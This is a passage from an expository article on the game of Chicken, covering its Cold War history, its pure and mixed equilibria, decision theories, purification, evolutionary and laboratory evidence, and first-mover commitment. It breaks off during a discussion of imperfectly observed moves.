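# Chicken and simultaneous-move games: mixed strategies, source-code reasoning and the first-mover advantage

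## The game of Chicken and what it means to move first

Chicken is a two-player game in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or carry on straight. Each would most like to carry on while the other swerves, and the worst result for both is a crash. The game is also called hawk-dove or snowdrift. According to Wikipedia's article *Chicken (game)*, "chicken" is the usual name in political science and economics.

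Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does, and nothing in the situation determines who should give way. A driver who can show that she has already settled on going straight has an advantage. If neither can do that, much depends on what each knows about the other, who might be a stranger, someone with a good record of predicting her, an exact copy of her, or a computer program whose code she can read. Theorists of rational choice disagree about several of these cases, partly over what a driver controls when she chooses.

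### Where the game came from

The 1955 film *Rebel Without a Cause* contains an early version of Chicken. Lawrence Freedman (2017) writes in the *New Statesman* that Californian teenagers in the film drive stolen cars towards a cliff edge, and the first to jump out is the chicken. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1959), who was then campaigning for nuclear disarmament, has two cars start from opposite ends of a long straight road, each with the wheels of one side on the white line down the middle. The driver who leaves the line first hears the other shout "Chicken!" and becomes an object of contempt. Russell attributed the sport to "some youthful degenerates" (in another printing, to the sons of very rich Americans).

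Russell was criticizing brinkmanship, the policy he associated with the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles. Dulles had told an interviewer in 1956 that the "necessary art" was to get "to the verge without getting into the war". Russell blamed both sides for playing at all. He also thought the danger would grow with repetition, because after a few lucky rounds loss of face would come to seem worse than annihilation, and then nobody would swerve.

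The comparison caught on, and Freedman notes that people likened the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to a game of Chicken while it was still going on. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books also likened the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's book *On Escalation* to Chicken. Kahn defined escalation there as a "competition in risk-taking". According to the foreword to the Routledge edition of Russell's book, Chicken fitted Cuba well enough but soon became a poor guide to the nuclear threat, because France and China built their own bombs and quarrelled with their allies. That seems right as history, and it also shows a limit of the game, which has only two players.

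Game theorists were studying Chicken by the mid-1960s. *2 × 2 games played once*, a later experimental paper, cites 1966 work by Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah for the use of Chicken as a laboratory model of "strategic preemption", meaning situations where acting before the other side is an advantage. The website Egwald, whose version of the game keeps the film's cliff and has the two drivers choose between jumping first and jumping last, lists Rapoport's 1966 book *Two-Person Game Theory* among its references.

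On the cliff top and on Russell's road, the drivers watch each other the whole way, and either can change her mind until the last second. In the simplest version in game theory, each driver makes a single choice without seeing the other's, and a table of four outcomes describes the game.

### The payoffs and the two pure equilibria

Call the actions Swerve and Straight, and the drivers Row and Column. A payoff is a number for how good a result is for a player, with everything she cares about already counted in it, the contempt as well as the injuries. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first. These are the standard payoffs, which Wikipedia's article has also used:

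| | Column: Swerve | Column: Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: Straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The high-prize payoffs differ only in what a driver gets for going Straight against a swerver:

| | Column: Swerve | Column: Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 3 |
| **Row: Straight** | 3, −1 | −10, −10 |

With the standard payoffs, the winner gains exactly what the loser gives up, so two drivers who took turns winning would average 0 each, no better than if both always swerved. With the high prize, they would average (3 − 1)/2 = 1 each, so they would gain from an arrangement about who goes straight.

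A payoff of −10 is too mild for a crash that kills the drivers, but this does not affect the pure equilibria, which depend only on the order of the four payoffs. Any numbers make a game of Chicken if winning is best, followed by both swerving, then swerving alone, then the crash.

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the other driver swerves, the best response is Straight, since a payoff of 1 or 3 is better than 0. If the other driver goes Straight, the best response is Swerve, since −1 is better than −10. A strategy is a rule for playing the game. A pure strategy always picks the same action, while a mixed strategy picks actions with set probabilities, for example by rolling a die and going Straight only on a six. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of strategies that are best responses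 to each other, so neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

A cell is a pure-strategy equilibrium if neither driver would gain by switching alone. With the standard payoffs, if both swerve, either driver could switch to Straight and get 1 instead of 0. If both go Straight, either could switch to Swerve and lose 1 instead of 10. If Row goes Straight and Column swerves, Row would drop from 1 to 0 by swerving, and Column would drop from −1 to −10 by going Straight, so this cell is an equilibrium. The cell where Column goes Straight and Row swerves is an equilibrium for the same reason. The high-prize table has the same two pure-strategy equilibria.

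Freedman writes that game theorists predicted that both players would swerve, since humiliation is preferable to death. The prediction is sensible for very cautious drivers, who look only at the worst outcome of each action (−1 for Swerve, −10 for Straight). But both swerving is not an equilibrium. If Row is confident that Column is that cautious, Row should go Straight to win, and Column can reason the same way about Row.

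So exactly one driver swerves in each pure equilibrium, but which one? The two equilibria are mirror images. Exchange the names Row and Column and one turns into the other, so any argument from the table that Row should be the one to go Straight works just as well for Column. Nor can the drivers settle it by picking the equilibrium they both like better, because each prefers the one in which the other gives way. If each expects to win, they crash. If each expects to lose, both swerve, and each finds out that she could have gone Straight safely. In either case both drivers have played their part in some equilibrium, and together they have missed both. (Chicken has a third equilibrium, a mixed one in which both drivers randomise.)

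In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In Chicken, going Straight gives a higher payoff only if the other driver swerves. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. Unlike Chicken, this game has no pure equilibrium, because the loser would always have done better by showing the other face.

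Changing one payoff turns Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each driver's payoff for swerving alone falls from −1 to −11. A driver who expects the other to go Straight now does better to crash (−10) than to swerve. Straight is then the best response to either action, so both drivers crash, though they would have been far better off if both had swerved. This is roughly what Russell predicted when he wrote that loss of face would come to seem more dreadful than annihilation.

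John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, thought that the nuclear standoff was already a Prisoner's Dilemma. As Field (2014) explains in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur*, von Neumann reasoned that a first strike had some chance of destroying the enemy's weapons or its will to retaliate, so striking was better whatever the enemy did, and the only defensible policy was to attack at once. Neither superpower did so in four decades of Cold War. Field attributes the failed prediction to the assumption that the players were rational and cared only for themselves, and does not fault von Neumann's choice of game given that assumption. Reading the standoff as Chicken removes the argument for attacking whatever the enemy does, but a single game of Chicken does not explain four decades of restraint on both sides either, because both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium.

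### What "first" means

In game theory, moves are simultaneous when each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if they choose at different times. Suppose Row writes "Straight" on a card on Monday and seals it in an envelope for a referee, who will steer Row's car accordingly. Column chooses on Friday, knowing that the envelope exists but unable to see inside it. On the standard account, Row gains no advantage by choosing first, because Column still has to guess his choice, just as she would if they had written their cards at the same moment.

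A first mover is a player whose choice is fixed and known to the other player before the other chooses. Row's envelope fixes his choice but doesn't reveal it to Column. A driver who shouts "I'm going straight!" with her hands still on the wheel has announced a choice she can still change. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window in full view, a trick Freedman mentions, meets both conditions if the other driver still has time to turn.

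The economist Thomas Schelling used a legal term, the "last clear chance", for that last proviso. He describes the doctrine in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). Before an accident there is a time when either party could prevent it, a later time when neither could, and very likely a period in between when only one of them could. The law holds that party responsible. Schelling observes that in strategy the advantage often goes to the party who leaves the last clear chance to the other. On Friday, Column has the last chance to prevent a crash, but it is not a clear one because she does not know whether there is a crash to prevent.

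Game theorists show the difference by drawing each version of the game as a tree. In the sequential version, Row moves first, so the tree starts at a point where Row chooses between two branches, Swerve and Straight. Each branch leads to a point where Column chooses between the same two moves, which gives the tree four endpoints. With the standard payoffs, listing Row's first, the players get (0, 0) if both swerve, (−1, 1) if Row swerves and Column goes straight, (1, −1) if Row goes straight and Column swerves, and (−10, −10) if both go straight.

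The tree for the simultaneous version has the same points, branches and payoffs, but adds a dotted line between Column's two points. The line means that she cannot tell which point she is at, so she must choose the same way at both. (Game theorists call such a group of points an information set.) Putting Column at the start of the tree and joining Row's two points instead would give the same payoff table.

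The dotted line also changes how many strategies Column has. She has two pure strategies with it, Swerve and Straight, and four without it, because a strategy must then give an action for each of Row's two moves: she can always swerve, always go Straight, copy Row, or do the opposite. Row has two in either tree. Seeing Row's move gives Column more strategies, but it may or may not leave her better off.

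### Four theories of how to choose

A Nash equilibrium is a property of a pair of strategies, so it is less help to one driver who has to act now, particularly if the other driver's choice is tied to hers. She needs a decision theory, which is a rule for ranking the acts open to a single agent. Four such theories come up often in arguments about opponents whose choices are tied to the agent's own.

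As an extreme case, suppose a driver's opponent is an exact copy of her, with the same memories and habits of thought, in an identical car with an identical view of the road. The two cannot communicate, but the copy goes through the same reasoning as she does, so they end up doing the same thing.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. A driver who follows CDT treats the copy's choice as a fact she doesn't know, because her own choice does not cause it. She gives each of the copy's possible choices a probability and uses those same probabilities to weigh each of her own acts.

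Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome, whether the act causes the outcome or only indicates it. Her swerving is almost conclusive evidence that the copy is swerving too, and the same holds for going Straight. She therefore evaluates each act by assuming that the copy does the same.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), she chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is run or predicted. She and the copy run the same procedure, so she compares what happens if it returns Swerve in both cars with what happens if it returns Straight in both. She would make the same comparison under EDT when facing an exact copy. But the two theories can differ when the drivers' acts are correlated for some reason other than shared reasoning, such as a drug that has made both of them reckless, because EDT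 can take that correlation into account and FDT does not.

In updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT, the agent follows the policy that looked best before she observed anything. A policy is a rule that gives an act for every observation she might make. Suppose that before the driver and her copy choose, one of them will see a red lamp and the other a green one. A driver who follows UDT asks which rule from colours to acts would have looked best beforehand, given that both of them would follow it. She then does what that rule prescribes for her colour, even if she would now rather have the other driver's role.

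## Two strangers who move at the same time

Two drivers who have never met approach each other, and each must choose without seeing what the other does. They have no way to tell which of the two pure equilibria to play. If both reason in the same way from the same table, they should choose the same strategy, but neither Swerve nor Straight is a best response to itself. The only strategy that is a best response to itself is a mixed one, in which each driver goes Straight with a particular probability.

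### How often to go Straight

Suppose Column goes Straight with probability p. If one action then gives Row a higher expected payoff (the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities), his best response is to choose it every time. He is willing to mix only if Straight and Swerve have the same expected payoff.

Write w for the payoff from winning, −l for swerving alone, −c for the crash and 0 for both swerving. In Chicken, w and l are positive and c is larger than l. Row's expected payoffs are then:

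- Swerve: (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−l) = −pl
- Straight: (1 − p) × w + p × (−c) = (1 − p)w − pc

Setting the two equal gives w = p(w + c − l), and so

p = w / (w + c − l).

The same calculation with the players swapped gives the probability of going Straight that Row must choose to keep Column indifferent. If both drivers go Straight with that probability, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is the mixed equilibrium.

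With the standard payoffs, p is 1/(1 + 10 − 1), or 10%. The drivers choose independently, so they crash 1% of the time, both swerve 81% of the time, and one of them wins the remaining 18% of the time. Each driver's expected payoff is −pl, or −0.1, compared with 0 if both swerved. The crash accounts for the whole difference, because a driver's wins and losses cancel out and a 1% chance of −10 is worth −0.1.

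With the high-prize payoffs, each driver goes straight with probability 3/(3 + 10 − 1), or 25%. The chance of a crash rises to 6.25%, and each driver expects −0.25. A bigger prize makes both drivers worse off because each goes after it more often.

Chicken must have at least one equilibrium, because John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has one if the players may use mixed strategies. A square can illustrate the idea behind his proof. Each point in it is a pair of strategies, with Row's probability of going Straight measured along the bottom and Column's up the side. An arrow runs from each point to the players' best responses. If both go Straight 5% of the time, each does best by always going Straight, so the arrow leads to the corner where both do so. If both go Straight half the time, the arrow leads to the corner where both swerve. Where a player is indifferent,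 every probability is a best response, so many arrows leave the point. An equilibrium is a point that is among its own best responses, which mathematicians call a fixed point.

A theorem from topology guarantees a fixed point under certain conditions. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, a set of notes for a Princeton course, check that games with mixed strategies meet those conditions. A player's mixed strategies form a closed set with no gaps, payoffs change smoothly with the probabilities, and any mixture of two best responses is also a best response. Without mixing, only the four corners of the square remain, and in matching pennies the arrows then circle the corners endlessly. In Chicken the square has three fixed points: the two corners where exactly one driver goes Straight, and the point where each goes Straight 10% of the time. The theorem provides no way to choose among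 them and doesn't show how players would reach any of them.

### What happens when the payoffs change

Suppose a crash has a payoff of −100 instead of −10 and the other standard payoffs stay as they are. Each driver now goes Straight 1% of the time, and each driver's expected payoff rises from −0.1 to −0.01. The payoff rises because a crash is ten times as bad but a hundred times as rare (1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100).

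This depends on both drivers knowing the new crash payoff and adjusting to it. If both kept going Straight 10% of the time, each driver's expected payoff would be −1, ten times worse than before. The formula compares two equilibria, so it only weakly supports the idea that making a real confrontation deadlier makes it safer.

Making it worse to back down has the opposite effect. If the payoff for swerving alone is −5 instead of −1, each driver goes Straight one time in six and has an expected payoff of about −0.83. At −9, each goes Straight half the time and the expected payoff is −4.5. This is a gradual version of Russell's fear about loss of face, because the drivers crash more often as humiliation becomes nearly as bad as the crash. Once the two are equally bad, the formula gives a probability of 1 that each driver goes Straight.

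If only Row's prize rises to 3, Column, surprisingly, is the one who goes Straight more often in the mixed equilibrium. Row's probability of going Straight has to keep Column indifferent, and Column's payoffs haven't changed, so it stays at 10%. Column's probability has to keep Row indifferent, so it rises to 25%. Row's expected payoff falls to −0.25 despite the larger prize, while Column's stays at −0.1.

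| Payoffs | Row goes Straight | Column goes Straight | Crash | Row expects | Column expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10% | 10% | 1% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| High prize for both | 25% | 25% | 6.25% | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Crash costs 100 | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Swerving alone costs 5 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 2.8% | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| High prize for Row only | 10% | 25% | 2.5% | −0.25 | −0.1 |

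An experiment that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published in 2001 gives good reason to doubt that people behave like the last row of this table. Their subjects played a version of matching pennies in which Row wants to match. In one treatment, Row gets four times as large a prize for matching on one action, Top, as for matching on the other. In equilibrium Row should still choose Top half the time, because Column's payoffs are unchanged, and Column should adjust instead. Foster (2026), who repeated the experiment with language models in *Do Language Models Mix?*, reports that 96% of Goeree and Holt's human subjects in Row's position chose Top.

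They went for the big prize. A driver with a prize of 3 would probably do the same and go Straight more than 10% of the time. If Column expected this, she should swerve. In matching pennies, play wouldn't settle there, because being predictable hurts Row and helps Column. In Chicken, the drivers would move toward the pure equilibrium in which Row wins, so a difference in prizes may matter more as a hint about who will yield than as a term in the formula.

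### Why would an indifferent driver mix?

If Row goes Straight 10% of the time, Column gets −0.1 whether she plays Swerve, Straight or any mixture of the two. Osborne and Rubinstein prove more generally that in a mixed equilibrium, every action a player uses with positive probability is a best response. So as long as Row sticks to 10%, Column loses nothing by always going Straight, or by never doing so. Her own 10% matters only for Row's incentives, which she has no reason of her own to care about, so the derivation doesn't explain why she would choose that figure.

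People do sometimes randomise on purpose. Osborne and Rubinstein mention poker players who bluff and governments that audit taxpayers at random, but they argue that mixed equilibrium doesn't capture why these players randomise. A tax authority wants taxpayers to know its audit rate and cares a good deal what that rate is, whereas a player in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent among her mixtures. Most attempts to justify the 10% therefore try to derive it without assuming that anyone randomises.

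### A small private reason

The economist John Harsanyi suggested in 1973 that the payoffs in the table are only approximate, because each driver also has some slight inclination that the other can't see. She may be in a bold mood that day, or want to impress a passenger.

Suppose that winning pays 1 + b, where b is a private bonus that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.1. Each driver knows her own bonus, and both know the range. If the other driver goes Straight with probability p, swerving pays −p as before, while going Straight pays (1 − p)(1 + b) − 10p. The second figure rises with b, so the best response is to go Straight if the bonus is above some cut-off t and to swerve if it is below. A driver whose bonus is exactly t is indifferent, which means that

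(1 − p)(1 + t) = 9p.

If both drivers use the same cut-off, p must also be the chance that a bonus exceeds t. That chance is 1 − t/0.1, so t = 0.1(1 − p). Solving the two equations gives a cut-off of about 0.089 and a p of about 10.8%. If the largest possible bonus is 0.01 instead of 0.1, p is about 10.08%, and it approaches 10% as the bonuses approach zero.

Neither driver randomises. A driver with a bonus of 0.05 swerves because she would expect to lose about 0.035 by going Straight. The other driver can't see the bonus, so he faces the same odds as if the first driver had rolled a ten-sided die. Harsanyi proved that, in nearly all finite games, one can approximate any mixed equilibrium by games with small private disturbances in which almost every player strictly prefers what she does. Economists call this purification.

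This is a good answer to the objection, though the reasons it supplies are very slight. Even a driver with the largest bonus, 0.1, gains less than 0.01 by going Straight, and her gain shrinks as the bonuses do. Osborne and Rubinstein also criticise a related reading, in which behaviour depends on private information that the players regard as irrelevant. They object that people usually have reasons for their choices, and that such behaviour would be fragile. For example, if a manager's decisions depend on what he eats for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could upset the equilibrium.

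Harsanyi's bonus answers the first complaint because it gives each driver a reason for their choice, but it does less to address fragility. If every driver's bonus rose by 0.05 and they all kept the old cut-off, about 61% would go Straight instead of 10.8%. They could adjust by moving the cut-off, but only once they knew about the change.

The pure equilibria also remain after purification. Even with the bonuses, if Row always goes Straight, Column should always swerve, and if Column always swerves, Row should always go Straight. So the bonuses explain how two drivers could play the mixed equilibrium without dice, but the argument that they would play it still depends on there being nothing to tell them apart. In games with several moves, some mixed equilibria cannot be purified. In *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024) attach independent disturbances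 to the payoffs at every endpoint of the game tree and propose this as a new rationale for keeping some equilibria and discarding others.

### What the other driver believes

Perhaps the 10% is a fact about Row's state of mind. On this view Column just swerves or goes Straight, and the probability measures how unsure Row is about which she will do. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, call such a belief a conjecture, and they ask what players would have to know for their conjectures to form a Nash equilibrium. For two players it is enough that each knows the payoffs, knows the other's conjecture, and knows that the other is rational, in the sense of maximising her expected payoff given what she believes. Neither has to know that the other knows any of this. (With three or more players the conditions are stronger.)

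The proof is easy to follow in Chicken. Suppose Row thinks that Column will go Straight with probability 10%, and Column thinks that Row will do so with probability 30%. Column then expects −0.3 from swerving and −2.3 from going Straight, so her only rational choice is to swerve. Row knows what she believes and that she is rational, so he should be certain that she will swerve, which contradicts his 10%. In general, if Row thinks Column might take some action, that action must be a best response to Column's conjecture about Row, and vice versa. With the standard payoffs, only three pairs of conjectures meet this condition: 10% on both sides, and the two pairs in which both drivers are certain, and agree, about which of them will swerve.

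A driver could know what a stranger believes about her if she knew what statistics he had seen. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has on how customers bargain, though they say they don't want to make too much of the story. Similarly, two drivers might both have read that one driver in ten goes Straight on this road, and each might know that the other has read it too. Their beliefs would then depend on how a whole population of drivers behaves, and that behavior still needs explaining.

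Osborne and Rubinstein object that an equilibrium in beliefs predicts very little. It implies only that each player chooses a best response to the equilibrium beliefs, and if a driver believes the other has a 10% chance of going Straight, both Swerve and Straight are best responses. Two drivers who hold that belief can both go Straight and crash, even though each has acted rationally. A driver who has decided to go Straight puts the chance of a crash at 10%, and one who has decided to swerve puts it at zero, so neither still estimates it at 1%.

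### One driver in ten

The road statistics could come from a population in which one driver in ten always goes Straight and the other nine always swerve. Someone who meets a random driver from this population faces the same odds as someone who meets a driver who rolls a ten-sided die and goes Straight with probability one in ten. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, treats the two cases as equivalent steady states.

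The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used this reading in the 1970s to study fights between animals. In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals compete for a resource worth V. A hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two doves get V/2 each. Two hawks fight, which reduces their combined payoff by F, so each gets (V − F)/2 on average. F is greater than V, and the equilibrium share of hawks is V/F. Hawk corresponds to Straight and Dove to Swerve. The standard Chicken payoffs are those of Hawk-Dove with V = 2 and F = 20, minus 1 in every cell, which doesn't change either player's best response.

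Animals inherit their behaviour, so no individual needs a motive to hit 10%. The share going Straight stays there because the payoffs change with it. If 15% of the population goes Straight, the average payoff is −0.65 for going Straight and −0.15 for swerving, so the swervers leave more offspring and the share falls. If only 5% goes Straight, the average payoff is 0.45 for going Straight and −0.05 for swerving, so the share rises. Human drivers who copy whoever is doing well would produce the same effect.

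Newcomers with a different strategy do badly too. Suppose 99% of a population goes Straight one time in ten, and the other 1% always goes Straight. The newcomers average a payoff of about −0.20, and everyone else averages about −0.12. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if any small group that plays differently earns less than the rest.

Osborne and Rubinstein accept the population interpretation for animals "or even flowers", but they ask what rules out the game's other steady states. The answer depends on which players meet each other.

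In the cases so far, any two members of the population may meet. Now suppose that northbound drivers meet only southbound drivers, and that each group learns only from its own experience. In both groups, 10% of drivers go Straight at first, but by chance the northbound share rises to 11%. Southbound drivers then get an average payoff of −0.21 from going Straight and −0.11 from swerving, so more of them swerve. When the southbound share going Straight falls to 9%, northbound drivers average 0.01 from going Straight and −0.09 from swerving, so more of them go Straight. That gives southbound drivers still more reason to swerve. The process ends with every northbound driver going Straight and every southbound driver swerving.

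A single population corrects the same accident, because the extra drivers who go Straight run into each other. With two populations they run only into the other group, which learns to get out of their way. The mix is still an equilibrium when there are two populations, but it is like a ball on a saddle. It returns to the middle if both shares are off by exactly the same amount, and otherwise it rolls down one side or the other. Which side depends on the accident that started it. (Conventions about who yields can get started in this way, without anyone agreeing to them.)

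### Hawks and doves in the laboratory

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested this contrast on students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. They ran eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. A hawk earned 15 against a dove and 0 against another hawk, while a dove earned 9 against another dove and 3 against a hawk. In the mixed equilibrium, two thirds of the students play Hawk and everyone earns 5, less than the 9 each would earn if all played Dove.

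Each session had 20 periods of two minutes. Students could switch between the actions at any time and watch their earnings change on the screen. In half of the periods, each student's payoff was an average over matches with everyone else in the session. In the other half, the experimenters divided the session into two fixed groups and matched each student only with members of the other group. The instructions mentioned both arrangements, but nobody told the students which was in force, the payoffs were the same in both, and the screen gave no obvious clue. Four sessions began with a single group and four with two groups. The software gave each student a random action at the start of every period so that the groups didn't carry on from where they had stopped.

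The observed figures below are estimates for the end of a period. Efficiency is total earnings as a share of the highest possible total. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is zero when everyone earns the same.

| | One population, predicted | One population, observed | Two populations, predicted | Two populations, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share playing Hawk | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
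| Gap between the two groups' Hawk shares | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Efficiency | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

(The predicted gap of 21 points with one population is the difference that chance alone would produce between two groups of six.)

With one population, the prediction is very accurate, and the students reached it within seconds. With two, they moved a long way towards a pure equilibrium but didn't reach it. Typically, one of the six students in the more hawkish group still played Dove, and one or two of the six in the other group still played Hawk. They still got impressively far, given that the pure equilibrium gives one group 15 and the other 3, and that the same groups showed no such split when everyone played everyone.

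The random starting actions affected which group came out on top, as the theory predicts. Sometimes they put one group's share of hawks above two thirds and the other's below. When this favoured the group that had been more hawkish at the end of the previous period, that group came out on top again in 17 of 19 cases. When it favoured the other group, the previously more hawkish group came out on top in only 9 of 20 cases.

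The experiment also bears on the puzzle about indifference. With one population, only about 60% of the students were playing the better-paying action at any moment, and this didn't improve with practice. Oprea and colleagues explain that the two actions paid almost the same after the first few seconds, so students had little to gain by choosing the better one. The overall share playing Hawk still matched the prediction. Their data also suggest that many students specialised, some mostly playing Hawk and others mostly playing Dove. We would expect this under the population reading, but it is hard to reconcile with everyone tossing the same weighted coin.

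Unlike strangers who meet once, these students had constant feedback and an average over many opponents, which seems to matter. Oprea and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which students played separate rounds. In one, with up to 70 rounds of a similar game, Van Huyck and colleagues found no convergence with a single population. In another, with 10 to 16 rounds, Friedman found that pairs of populations came within one player of the predicted pure equilibrium in only 14% of cases. Two drivers in their first game of Chicken have no earlier rounds to learn from, so the evidence that each will go Straight with a probability of 10% is weak.

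Foster notes that in laboratory studies of mixed equilibria, overall frequencies often approach equilibrium while individual subjects depart from it, and that professionals who play repeatedly for high stakes come closer. Most evidence from outside the laboratory comes from sport. Foster's remark about professionals rests on Walker and Wooders's work on tennis (2001) and two studies of soccer penalties, by Chiappori and colleagues (2002) and by Palacios-Huerta (2003). A tennis server who mixes correctly should win the point equally often whichever side she serves to, and this prediction can be tested.

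But tennis serves and penalty kicks resemble matching pennies more than Chicken. A server loses points if the receiver can predict her serve, so she has a reason to be unpredictable and years of practice at it. A driver in Chicken who is going Straight wants the other driver to predict it.

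## One driver who visibly moves first

The simplest way for Row to be predictable is to move first, where Column can see him. If he locks his steering and she sees which way he has locked it while she still has time to choose, she doesn't have to guess his move.

### Solving the game from the end

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, working out the last choice first. Here the last choice is Column's, and her best response is to do the opposite of what Row has done. Row can predict this, so he knows he will get 1 if he goes Straight and −1 if he swerves. He therefore goes Straight and wins.

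Each driver expected −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium, so Row gains 1.1 by leading and Column loses 0.9 by following. With the high prize, Row gets 3 and Column gets −1, whereas each expected −0.25 in the mixed equilibrium. Their combined payoff is higher than before because nobody crashes, but Column does worse, even though seeing Row's move gives her more strategies.

Backward induction rules out some Nash equilibria. Suppose Column vows to go Straight whatever Row does. If Row believes her, his best response is to swerve, so she never has to carry out the vow and has no reason to drop it. This is a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game in which the follower wins. Backward induction excludes it because Column would abandon the vow if Row went Straight anyway, since swerving would then raise her payoff by 9. Economists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if the players' strategies are still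 best responses at every point from which the rest of the game could be played on its own, including points the players never reach.

Row does need Column to respond sensibly. If she fails to swerve with probability e, his expected payoff from going Straight is 1 − 11e, which beats the mixed equilibrium's −0.1 only if e is below 10%. If the crash payoff were −100 instead of −10, leading would beat the mixed equilibrium only if e were below 1%.

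### An option worth losing

Herman Kahn gave the best-known version of the steering-wheel trick in *On Escalation*. His skilful player gets into the car drunk, throws whisky bottles out of the window so that everybody knows he is drunk, and wears very dark glasses. At high speed he pulls off the steering wheel and throws that out too. Kahn adds that the player has a problem if his opponent isn't watching or has had the same idea.

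Row gains from throwing away his steering wheel only because Column sees it and reacts. In a decision that involves nobody else, throwing away an option never helps a rational person, who could always have left it unused. The same is true in Chicken as long as Column's behaviour stays fixed. If she doesn't notice the wheel on the road and goes Straight 10% of the time, Row expects −0.1, the same as if he had kept the wheel. If she goes Straight 20% of the time, he expects −1.2, whereas with the wheel he could swerve and expect −0.2.

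Schelling makes this point in *The Art of Commitment* with a soldier who has a bridge behind him. An enemy who thinks the soldier will run if pressed may keep advancing, and the soldier may well run. If the soldier burns the bridge in view of the enemy, the enemy knows that he will have to fight, and must decide again whether to advance. The soldier would still rather run than fight, but he no longer can.

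Kahn's missing wheel commits a driver to going Straight, while his dark glasses keep a driver from responding to the other's move. If Column puts on a blindfold before Row locks his steering, and Row sees her do it, locking the steering cannot influence her choice and the drivers are back in the simultaneous game. She would give up anything less than 0.9 in payoff for that, if she expects the mixed equilibrium to follow. But if she puts the blindfold on in secret, Row will go Straight on the assumption that she is watching.

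### Committing to a probability

A leader might do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. Suppose Row fits his car with a device that steers Straight with probability q, and Column can inspect the setting but not the result. She swerves if q is above 10% and goes Straight if it is below, since 10% is the probability at which she is indifferent. Row's expected payoff is then:

- if q is above 10%, Column swerves and he gets q × 1 = q
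- if q is below 10%, Column goes Straight and he gets −(1 − q) − 10q = −1 − 9q

The first expression rises with q and reaches 1 when q is 1. The second never exceeds −1. So Row does best by choosing Straight with certainty, and the device gives him no advantage over locking the wheel. This holds in any game of Chicken, because when Column swerves, Row's payoff rises as he shifts probability from Swerve to Straight.

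In matching pennies, by contrast, visibly choosing a face first is a disadvantage. Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, and Row wins if the coins match. If Row visibly shows heads first, Column shows tails and Row loses. If Row instead commits to showing heads with probability h, and Column knows h but not which face Row will show, Column picks the face Row is less likely to show. Row's expected payoff is then −|2h − 1|. Row does best with h = 1/2, which gives him 0, the same as when the players move together.

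In some games a mixed commitment beats a pure one. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, with payoffs as follows (the leader's first):

| | Follower: Small | Follower: Medium |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: Large** | 6, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader: Medium** | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms move at the same time, the leader prefers Medium whatever the follower does, and both get 4. If the leader visibly commits to Large, the follower chooses Small and the leader gets 6. But the follower still prefers Small as long as Large is more likely than not, so a leader who commits to Large with a probability just over one half gets almost 6.5.

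Von Stengel and Zamir show in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004) that the leader's equilibrium payoff is unique, except in games with special ties among the payoffs. This payoff is at least as high as any the leader could get in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, or if a shared random signal told both players what to do. They add in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010) that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players.

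So a leader who can commit to any probability does not lose by going first in an ordinary two-player game. When the follower sees the leader's actual move, whether going first helps him depends on her reply. In Chicken, she responds to Straight by swerving, which is what he wants. In matching pennies, she makes the reply he least wants. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, she defects whatever she sees, so the order makes no difference.

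*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that if the leader's best commitment is a pure action, and there are no awkward ties, then that action and the follower's reply are a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. If the leader preferred some other action against that reply, he could do better by mixing in a little of it, which wouldn't change the reply. The firm that commits to Large could gain this way, since it would rather produce Medium once the follower has settled on Small. A driver who has gone Straight against a swerver has nothing better to switch to, so going first in Chicken just picks one of the simultaneous game's two pure equilibria.

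### When the follower may misread the move

So far Column has seen Row's move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of Column misreading Row's move eliminates the first-mover advantage.

Suppose a lookout tells Column over the radio which way Row has locked his steering, and is wrong 1% of the time. Under Column's vow, Row swerves and Column goes Straight whatever the lookout reports.

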